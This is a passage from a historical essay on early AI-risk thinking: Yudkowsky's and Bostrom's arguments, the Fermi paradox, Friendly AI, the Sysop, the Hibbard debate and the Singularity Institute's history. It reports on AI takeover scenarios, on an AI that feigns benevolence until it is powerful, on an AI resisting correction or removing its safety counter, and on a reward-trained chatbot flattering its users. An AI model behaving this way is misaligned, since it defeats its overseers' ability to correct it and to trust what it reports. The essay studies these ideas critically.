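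Yudkowsky reduced the matter to three questions: whether superintelligences need atoms or energy, whether they value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need atoms and don't value humans, he said, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions.

### The empty sky

Bostrom was more confident about what a superintelligence would do, and predicted in his 1998 comment that it would start "a spherical colonization wave" that would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, such a wave would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) estimate that colonising the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years. Both times are short compared with the age of the galaxy's disc, which is about 10 billion years. If Singularities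 happen to every intelligent species, as Yudkowsky claimed, one of them should have reached us long ago.

This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" Vinge had suggested that civilisations beyond the Singularity are too strange for people to interact with. Bostrom disagreed because he expected their expansion to be easy to predict. Vinge then conceded that self-destruction would explain the silence better than the Singularity does. That explanation is weaker if an AI kills its makers, because the AI remains and can expand in their place.

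Hanson gave the puzzle its best-known form in "The Great Filter", an essay he revised in 1998. He listed the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads between the stars, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, large brains and the present stage of human history. Since nobody seems to have completed them all, at least one must be extremely unlikely. If that step is in the past, humans have been very lucky, but if it is in the future, they probably won't spread to the stars either. He thought finding independently evolved life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easy and a future obstacle more probable.

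How strongly the silence counts against expansion depends on how many civilisations have had the chance to expand. If a thousand have arisen in the galaxy, and each had a 1 per cent chance of starting an unstoppable wave, the chance that none did is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of silence, each civilisation's probability would have to be about 0.07 per cent, which would suggest that something nearly always stops expansion. If only one other civilisation has ever arisen, there would be an even chance of silence even if it had a 50 per cent chance of expanding.

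In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that there may well have been no other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each step needed to produce one, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. The paper's simplified example has nine steps, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If every step has the average probability of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations and almost certainly has at least one. But if the nine probabilities vary independently over the whole range, about a fifth of such galaxies have none, because a few very low values are enough to make the product tiny.

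Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on the scientific literature to put the chance that humans are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Milky Way, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. These figures depend on how uncertain biologists actually are about the origin of life. If the estimates are roughly right, the lack of any sign of aliens is weak evidence that anything stops a superintelligence from expanding, and it gives people no particular reason to expect their own extinction.

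Armstrong and Sandberg had made the Fermi paradox harder to dismiss by including other galaxies. They calculated that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or to about 4 billion at 99 per cent of it. The launches might take only six hours of the Sun's output. That much energy is plausible because, without losses, it could accelerate about 5,000 tonnes to half the speed of light for each of the 116 million galaxies. The probes would still have to survive collisions with dust, slow down and copy themselves on arrival, which nobody has tested. If they can, civilisations in millions of galaxies have had time to reach ours, so the paradox can't be explained just by supposing that the Milky Way happens to contain only one civilisation.

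*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) explains the empty sky in a way that allows expansion to be unstoppable. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the space it occupies. Anyone living inside a grabby civilisation's territory would not see an empty sky, so newcomers like humans can appear only where no grabby civilisation has arrived yet.

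Fast expansion also gives little warning. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light, light from the start of its expansion reaches us after a billion years and its ships arrive about 110 million years later. At half the speed of light, the ships would arrive a billion years after the light.

Hanson and colleagues cite as evidence that humans seem to have appeared very early. If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. But if grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, nobody can appear later, and humans are no longer unusually early. The model predicts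 that humans or their descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model assumes that only other grabby civilisations stop a grabby civilisation, so its fit to the data is at best indirect support for Bostrom's wave. The argument from earliness would also be weaker if planets around small stars were poor places for life, which astronomers haven't settled. The argument wouldn't fail for that reason alone, because Hanson and colleagues find that humans look early unless habitable planets are short-lived and life also needs fewer than two very unlikely steps.

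In other explanations, civilisations are common but their expansion is slow or hard to see. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth. But a civilisation could give up exponential growth and still fill the galaxy, because the volume it occupies grows only with the cube of time if it expands at a constant speed. Civilisations might also be waiting for the universe to cool, since the minimum energy for a computation falls with temperature.

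*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving signs detectable from far away. If so, an empty sky would show only that civilisations which use up whole galaxies are rare or absent. The paper recommends searching for objects such as alien machinery on the Moon, which lunar photographs might reveal. This makes the idea testable, though finding nothing would be only weak evidence against it. Such quiet machines would also use very little of what they passed through, unlike the superintelligences that people on the list feared.

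The silence doesn't show whether a settled solar system could keep out a later arrival. A defender has the output of a whole star and an attacker has only what it brings, but a kilogram moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. If someone launched it from the nearest star, it would hit less than six months after people saw the launch, or only about two weeks after at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Unlike a planet, a swarm of small habitats could move out of the way.

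In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want governments to have rules for claiming resources in space in place before AI speeds up industry, because whoever takes those resources first might gain a lasting advantage. A head start would be less useful to people fleeing a superintelligence. If their ship left at 1 per cent of the speed of light and the superintelligence followed 50 years later at half the speed of light, it would catch them in about a year.

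## From welcoming an unstoppable Singularity to fearing it

People who thought they could not stop, resist or outrun a superintelligence still had to decide whether to welcome it. In 1998, Yudkowsky welcomed it, telling Hanson's readers that if it came to a choice between humanity and the superintelligences, "I'm with Them". Three years later, he still believed that nobody could stop a superintelligence, but he had changed his mind about what its goals would be. That year he published a book-length plan for keeping it from killing everyone.

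### Morality as a question of fact

In 1998, Yudkowsky thought that moral questions had true answers, much as mathematical questions do. He expected a superintelligence to be better than people at finding these answers, more likely to be influenced by them and better able to act on them. He wrote that if it exterminated humanity, its reasons would be so compelling that its victims would agree if they were as intelligent as it was.

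He therefore advised programmers not to impose goals on an AI. His seed AI would start without knowing what was good. It would reason that a more intelligent mind was more likely to find out, so it would want to improve itself whatever the answer was. He also thought this was safer, because an order to serve humans depends on what the AI takes "serve" and "humans" to mean, and those meanings could change as it rewrote itself. If its reasoning went wrong, an AI with an imposed goal would also keep acting, whereas one whose goals all came from its reasoning would lose them and stop.

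In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky predicted that imposed goals wouldn't last anyway. Each time an AI redesigned itself, it could work out any well-justified goal again, but nothing would restore an arbitrary goal once it was lost. He saw an 85 per cent chance that beyond some point the rational goals were certain to win, at least in any seed AI humans could design. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate as a superintelligence.

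He knew this was a gamble. He admitted that the ultimate good might require using people as raw material, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was just a product of evolution. He worried less that life might be meaningless, because if no goal has any value, it doesn't matter which plan people follow. This reasoning leaves out the most dangerous case, which is that human happiness may matter a great deal to humans even though no argument would persuade every possible mind to care about it. A superintelligence could then reason without error, pursue a different goal, and destroy everything people value.

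### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom gave the opposite view in the same discussion. He expected a superintelligence to have the values its creators gave it and never to change the most fundamental ones. He thought it was a mistake to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose, since that tendency was at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

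Bostrom didn't explain why the AI would keep such a silly goal, but the reason is fairly simple. Suppose the AI considers rewriting itself to care about human happiness. It would judge this change by its current goal, and it would decide against the change because the new version would build fewer benches. A more intelligent AI would predict the loss of benches more accurately, but it still would have no reason to prefer happiness.

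An AI might still lose its goals because of a programming error or because they were never clear. Yudkowsky's worry about words changing their meaning also applies to good goals, so a programmer can't assume that a kind AI will stay kind.

Bostrom wasn't very alarmed in 1998. He thought a superintelligence would get unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one that wanted park benches. He expected the future to follow one of a few "tracks", each set by a value that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. The superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it reached to produce as much as possible of what they valued.

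Put together, these ideas lead to a much more frightening conclusion:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. Once it exists, nobody can stop it or change its goals.
3. It will keep the goals it starts with, whether or not they are good.
4. Its goals must therefore be right before it starts.

In 1998, Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligence was unavoidable and irresistible. He wanted it as soon as possible because he trusted it to find good goals by itself. Someone who lacks that trust, and who knows how often programmers make mistakes, has good reason to fear the same event.

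### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his reversal in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2008. In "That Tiny Note of Discord", he recalled that in 2000 he still thought building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. He began working on giving an AI a morality only as a fallback, in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. "My Naturalistic Awakening" describes how he later came to see a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards particular outcomes, as natural selection does without any concern for what is right. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he acknowledged that his earlier plans could have destroyed the world.

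He wrote these posts years later, partly as lessons in how to think, so they may make the story tidier than it was. But his writing from the time also shows the change. In 1998, discussing how soon the Singularity might come, he said he would have given it a 5 per cent chance of happening when Lenat first ran EURISKO. By 2001 he was using the same program as an example of carelessness. He called the risk tiny, but found it disturbing that nobody seemed to have considered it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

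### Creating Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however far it advances. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because the AI might not stay that way. He also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

He compared this with planning a toll bridge. Someone cautiously estimating its income assumes that few drivers will use it, but a cautious engineer assumes that far too many will, most of them in heavy lorries. Similarly, Friendly AI had to survive a takeoff that lasted hours, even if a slower one seemed more realistic. In fact, he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. A traffic-control AI might endanger a few million people, but a superintelligence would endanger all six billion then alive, and even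 a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to six million expected deaths. He therefore wanted the first version that could surpass humans to contain no unrecoverable errors.

He considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he didn't expect anyone to program perfect morals. The AI was supposed to correct the errors itself, by treating its goals as uncertain and everything the programmers told it as evidence about the right goals.

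An AI that is unsure whether its actions are good might accept correction. Suppose it thinks an action has an equal chance of being worth 10 or −10 to people. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0. If it asks first, and the programmers forbid the action when it's harmful, the expected value is 5, so it has a reason to ask. But once it's 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so even a slight delay could make asking seem pointless. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses incentives of this kind formally.

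Yudkowsky saw a related problem. A superintelligence might understand its programmers so well that it already knew everything they could say, and they could no longer teach it anything. He called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". He hoped that the AI would keep doing what the programmers would have told it to do, but this assumes that it already cares about their reasons. If it doesn't, they can no longer correct it.

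For simpler AIs, he proposed a counter of self-improvements that nobody had reviewed. If an AI normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, it would stop improving itself when the counter reached 50,000. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. The program would check the counter after every improvement, because the AI could change a lot within an hour. He conceded that the counter would miss an AI that took off through a few very large improvements, and that an advanced AI would probably remove the counter unless the AI agreed with the counter's purpose.

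Yudkowsky had once feared that his own board would delay a seed AI. He now wanted the AI to wait while its programmers caught up, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" in the meantime. But he wanted the wait to be short, in case a less careful project overtook them.

### Careful haste

Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence soon. He argued that as computers became more powerful, less skilled people would be able to build an AI, but making it Friendly would be no easier. A long delay would therefore give more careless people the chance to build one first. He also thought people would cling to any plan that seemed to avoid danger completely, even if it was riskier overall. In his example, one plan has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of extinction, which makes a total risk of 85.5 per cent. The other plan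 has a fixed 20 per cent risk.

He rejected Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies because Joy kept writing that "we" should give them up, as if humanity could act as one. He suggested that anyone who thought it could should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, as a test. He was equally doubtful about official review boards, because a board would help only if it understood the problem better than at least one of the leading projects, and its mistakes could hold back all the others. He expected the best researchers to run the most advanced projects, and to be the people most likely to make an AI Friendly.

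Bostrom's concern also grew. In "Existential Risks" (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Yudkowsky had already quoted the definition in 2001, presumably from a draft. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He also warned that people can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because they may not survive the first error.

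The mathematical example is more troubling than the park benches because asking a computer to solve a problem is something many people would actually do. The serious mistake that Bostrom mentioned in 1998 could therefore be an ordinary one, such as a reasonable request that leaves out everything else people care about.

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom used paperclips instead of benches as his example. He also argued that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately make itself unfriendly, just as someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't really your friend. Like Yudkowsky, he still favoured building a superintelligence carefully and as soon as possible. He thought that if it was feasible, someone would probably build it eventually, so people would have to take the risk anyway. He also thought that if it came before nanotechnology,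 it could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both in turn.

### A superintelligence to restrain the others

Even after people built a Friendly AI, the next superintelligence might have much worse goals. If humans can't resist a superintelligence, only another superintelligence can protect them from it, and the protector probably has to come first. Yudkowsky's "Sysop", short for system operator, was meant to provide this protection, and he and his critics were already arguing about it in 2000.

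The Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with their own share, but it would be physically impossible to kill or harm anyone without permission. In Yudkowsky's 2001 version, the first Friendly superintelligence develops nanotechnology and either becomes the Sysop or builds it. It then offers everyone on Earth a choice between staying there and uploading (moving their minds onto computers), with an equal share of the solar system. Divided equally among six billion people, the Sun's output would give each person about 3,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

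He had two reasons for wanting a single Sysop. If every new superintelligence set up its own independent world, sooner or later one of them would attack the rest. And if the worlds had perfect defences, nobody could rescue people whose ruler tortured them.

In the argument about cards, if each new superintelligence has an independent 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one is an aggressor passes 50 per cent with the thirty-sixth. With a Sysop, the risk stays at about 2 per cent because there is only one draw, but if that one superintelligence is the aggressor, nobody can stop it. A group of good superintelligences might also be able to contain a newcomer, in which case the risk wouldn't keep growing. Yudkowsky himself wrote that whether attack beats defence at the limits of technology "could go either way".

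A common objection was that nobody should have so much power. Yudkowsky answered that humans abuse power because they evolved to do so, and that an AI wouldn't have this tendency. He may have been right about ambition, but a Sysop without ambition could still make a mistake and enforce it everywhere. Even its simple rule about consent leads to hard cases. He took one from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which someone who has gone mad may suffer for thousands of years because they can no longer authorise help. He asked whether they could have authorised it in advance.

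In his post warning of a "Behemoth", Leitl also asked how one mind could settle disputes between places light-minutes or light-years apart. He asked what would happen if the mind consisted of many separate nodes and one made a decision the others disliked. He doubted that any program could predict what another would do in all circumstances. He also asked how much computing power the Sysop would need to work out which course was best for society, and how much would be left for everyone else.

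His question about distance is the hardest to answer, because parts of the Sysop that are too far apart to consult one another would have to keep the same goals for as long as the system lasted. His question about predicting society matters less, because a Sysop that only prevents violence doesn't have to find the best possible future. But it would have to recognise dangerous inventions, including a new superintelligence, and some of these might look harmless until someone switched them on.

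Bostrom used the more general term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In "What Is a Singleton?" (2006), he wrote that this agency must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races and other harmful competition, but that a bad one might ruin the whole future of civilisation. A singleton run by people could in principle stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which weakens the argument that only a superintelligence can protect people from another superintelligence.

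### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed with Yudkowsky that everything depended on an AI's values, but disagreed about who would choose them. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) criticised the Singularity Institute for trusting researchers' good intentions. He wrote that researchers would have the ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, and their owners would choose the AIs' values, which would be profit if the owners were companies and political and military power if they were governments. He expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He thought only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency that monitored the development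 of AI.

Yudkowsky replied the same night that there was "nothing to fight over". He said an AI with a fixed set of values, whoever chose them, would be a disaster for its owners too. He wanted an AI that could improve its morals as people and civilisations do. He thought anyone who understood the problem well enough to build one would not want to use it for profit or power. He was more afraid of people with huge computers who might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

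He also listed the assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that no AI would be "first", that everyone's AIs would improve at about the same rate, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He rejected all of them, but conceded that if AIs couldn't rapidly improve themselves, and officials could understand what was at stake, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

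Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, thought the main division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. This seems right. If the first seed AI might become a superintelligence overnight, a regulator can help only by controlling who runs it. If AI improves over years, a regulator also has time to inspect products, punish companies and rewrite bad rules.

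On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. He said no one who had proposed regulating AI had met this challenge. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. That argument is a reason to look for a good regulation, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### Smiling faces

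Hibbard wanted AIs to learn to value human happiness through reinforcement, by being rewarded when they produced it. Experts in human behaviour would teach them to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky's guidelines left the AIs' teachers largely unsupervised, but Hibbard wanted them to undergo public monitoring and the sort of screening used for people who control major weapons.

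Yudkowsky objected that drugging everyone into euphoria would meet the standard, and so would making vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins, or predicted it could win the resulting fight.

They argued about this again in June 2006, after Yudkowsky wrote a draft paper that used Hibbard's earlier proposal as an example of failure. Yudkowsky compared it to a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He imagined training an AI with three human smiles as good examples, and dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. The AI might learn to count only human smiles as good, or drawings of smiley faces too. Both rules fit all the training examples, so more computing power wouldn't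 help it work out which one the programmers meant.

Hibbard thought the story was inconsistent because it required an AI that could take over the world but couldn't tell a smiley face from a person. He argued that if people rewarded the AI for classifying things as they did, it would learn what they meant. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence could tell the two apart, but might still put them in the same category.

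Language models have since provided evidence for one of Hibbard's points. They learned many ordinary human distinctions from examples, including the difference between a smiley face and a person. But a system can correctly interpret what people mean and still pursue whatever earned it rewards during training. Yudkowsky's mannequins are therefore a better objection than his smiley faces, because an AI could build them even if it could distinguish them from people.

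By then Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness, and thought the AI should keep learning to recognize it. He had also added several safeguards. One was to count dead people as having the lowest possible happiness, to stop an AI built to raise average happiness from killing unhappy people. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 10, 10 and 1. If the dead aren't counted, killing the third person raises the average from 7 to 10. If they count as 0, it lowers the average to about 6.7. Yudkowsky dismissed these safeguards as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He objected that Hibbard was removing bad outcomes one at a time, while a superintelligence could find others that nobody had thought of.

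But Yudkowsky had no working alternative. When Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. Five years after publishing his solution, he had abandoned it but still believed the problem was real.

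### Whether the goals have to be right at the start

The conclusion that an AI's goals must be right before it starts depends on people being unable to correct them afterwards. In a slow takeoff, people could watch how weaker AIs behaved, fix the mistakes and apply what they learned to each new version. They would still need to get the goals right before losing the ability to change them, but that could be years after the first AI was switched on.

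How much this helps depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose an AI has ten flaws. Nine are visible in tests, and each round of testing finds half of the visible flaws that remain. After ten rounds, the visible flaws will almost certainly be gone. But if the tenth flaw appears only when the AI is strong enough to resist correction, as in Yudkowsky's story of the mannequins, it will still be there after a thousand rounds. To find it, researchers would need to examine the AI's goals directly or make the AI believe it was already strong enough to resist correction.

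Developers have so far been able to correct some visible mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, partly because of how the company had used their ratings in training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The AI had learned to please people instead of helping them, which is a mild version of what Yudkowsky warned Hibbard about. But it could not hide the problem or stop OpenAI from replacing it, so the company did not have to get its values right the first time.

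People also have to want to make the correction. OpenAI lost little by withdrawing flattery that users were mocking in public, but a company might hesitate to withdraw an AI that earned most of its income, especially if its competitors kept theirs. Hibbard's proposed agency could help by ordering every company to make the same repair. Even Hibbard didn't expect the agency to slow AI down much. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he said that too many people, from soldiers to medical researchers, had strong reasons to speed up AI's progress. He still wanted a political movement for AI that would benefit everyone.

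## How the claim shaped the first AI risk organisations

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute already intended to build a superintelligence when he stopped trusting one to find good goals by itself. Its plans and papers from 2000 to 2012 show its purpose changing from hastening a Singularity to making one safe. Its staff still believed that people could not prevent a superintelligence for long or resist one, and this belief led to several of their decisions.

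### From hastening a Singularity to making one safe

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky defined the goal as the existence of at least one being with more than human intelligence and enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. To get there quickly, he wanted to give away an AI that helped programmers write and debug software, so that an industry would improve it for profit. The easiest path also required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and supercomputer vendors who would believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run what he called the Last Program.

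According to Timelines Wiki, the Institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on risk to 2005, but the tax returns suggest a slower change, since building the AI was still the Institute's stated main purpose in 2006.

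The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August, gave a broader mission, "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which also covers AI that other people build. Yudkowsky had not given up on building such an AI himself. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation, hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), he was going to attend a conference at Google, hoping to make connections for a future Friendly AI team.

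The Institute later sold its annual Singularity Summit conference and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, as *The Singularity Wars* describes, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to forget the word "Singularity" and called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

### Choices that followed from the claim

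The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) put mathematical theory in the first phase of the institute's research and most of the work of designing and building a system in the second. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave a reason for this order. A self-improving AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without causing a catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the chance for each change would have to be about one in 100 million.

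Nobody could establish odds like that by trial and error, so they hoped for something closer to a proof. They thought strong guarantees about an AI's motives might be possible because the way a computer chip runs code is almost perfectly predictable. Their example was Deep Blue. Someone who inspects the program can't tell whether it will beat Kasparov, but might be able to confirm that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

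They also doubted that watching an AI's behaviour would show whether it was safe. An unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was powerful, because people who discovered its real goals would destroy it. Good behaviour in a test would therefore be expected from both a safe AI and a dangerous one that understands its situation.

Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned Joy's call for global restrictions, but thought that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". Vinge had made the same argument seventeen years earlier. They still listed international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race among the subjects that needed research. The 2011 plan, however, has no item on regulation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) recommended ways to make a controlled intelligence explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one.

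This reasoning made the first self-improving AI enormously important, because if it prevents or controls its successors, nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it to the first molecule that could copy itself, which did not copy itself very well but shaped all later life.

The claim isn't the only explanation for these choices. Theory was also affordable for a charity with a budget of about $541,000 in 2009, and it suited Yudkowsky, who had no laboratory or degree. The claim's influence is clearest in the passages on treaties and testing, where the Institute gave its reasons. In notes of a 2013 meeting, also from Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky gave another reason for relying on a small team, saying that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't particularly expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

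### From the mailing lists to Oxford and LessWrong

Bostrom brought the subject into a university in 2005 by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg soon joined him. In 2003, Bostrom had published his paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, treats as the guiding text for the transhumanists' turn towards safety.

"Astronomical Waste" shows how someone who wanted a technological future as soon as possible could end up arguing for caution. Bostrom estimated that colonising nearby galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. But if the colonised future lasts a billion years, adding one percentage point to the risk of losing it forfeits as many lives on average as a delay of ten million years. Anyone who adds up lives in this way should therefore accept a very long delay in return for a little more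 safety. The calculation doesn't work for people who mainly want to be alive to see the future themselves, as many Extropians did.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. Participants already saw the links between these groups. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told another mailing list, about theories of multiple universes, that Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board and that the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined it. Dai described LessWrong as sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky, and said many people at the Singularity Institute had followed the multiverse list for years.

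LessWrong became a recruiting ground for the Institute. The 2011 plan put the site's traffic at more than 100,000 visitors a month and listed the site as a place to find supporters and collaborate on research problems. The Institute also intended to look for researchers at programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad.

In the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky, Hanson, Sandberg, Drexler and Shulman. He also used Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" for the machine in his takeover scenario. This is direct evidence of influence, but the influence ran both ways. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would keep whatever goals it started with, when Yudkowsky still believed the opposite.

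### Founders and investors

The same acknowledgements include Elon Musk, who would help found OpenAI in 2015, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. The Institute's research page had earlier credited Legg's work on the theory of general intelligence, and he had commented on one of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Legg and Hassabis also got money through this circle. The investor Peter Thiel had supported the Institute since the winter of 2005–06, when he led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000. Cade Metz, a technology reporter, writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Legg and Hassabis met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel's fund then invested in DeepMind.

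Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the charity evaluator GiveWell in an interview that the Institute was the first group to draw his attention to the problem of Friendly AI (GiveWell 2011). He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic.

For OpenAI, the evidence comes from its founders' statements. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, whom he credited with doing more than anyone else to speed up general AI, so the remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky mattered but poor evidence of how much.

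None of these people had to accept the whole argument. Someone can read that the first superintelligence will decide the future and conclude either that nobody should build it yet or that careful people should build it first. The Institute itself drew the second conclusion in 2000. Its staff later warned mostly about careless projects, but some of the people they reached founded well-funded projects of their own.

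### Karnofsky's critique

In 2012, supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, to evaluate it. He declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He summarised its beliefs as including the claim that an AI would be so much more powerful than humans that they "will not be able to stop it". This claim wasn't his main criticism, and he wrote that he would have found the case strong enough to deserve investment if the only doubts were about how powerful such an AI would be and whether it would attack.

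Karnofsky used the claim that nothing local could stop a Singularity against the Institute's own plan. He argued that the harder an AI would be to stop, the more reckless it would be to switch it on because of an untested theory. Even if the Institute's researchers designed an AI they believed to be Friendly, and a hundred of the world's best experts checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail when people can't correct them along the way. He quoted Dai's comment that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing.

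He thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the last step of a program:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given result.
2. Either display the action and the reasons for it (a tool), or carry it out (an agent).

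He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, even for an AI far more intelligent than people. Such a tool could then help them design and test a safe agent. He doubted that anyone reckless enough to build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals, would use the Institute's theory, so he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Karnofsky also doubted there would be a sudden jump from specialised programs to a general superintelligence. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. If both his estimates are right, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the distinction matters and an AI built on the theory turns out well.

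Karnofsky also had complaints about the organisation. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It published little, and had few impressive endorsements for an organisation making such large claims. After watching Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak at Singularity Summits, he had the impression that both disagreed with it.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and accepted much of this. He wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or incorrect but ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing.

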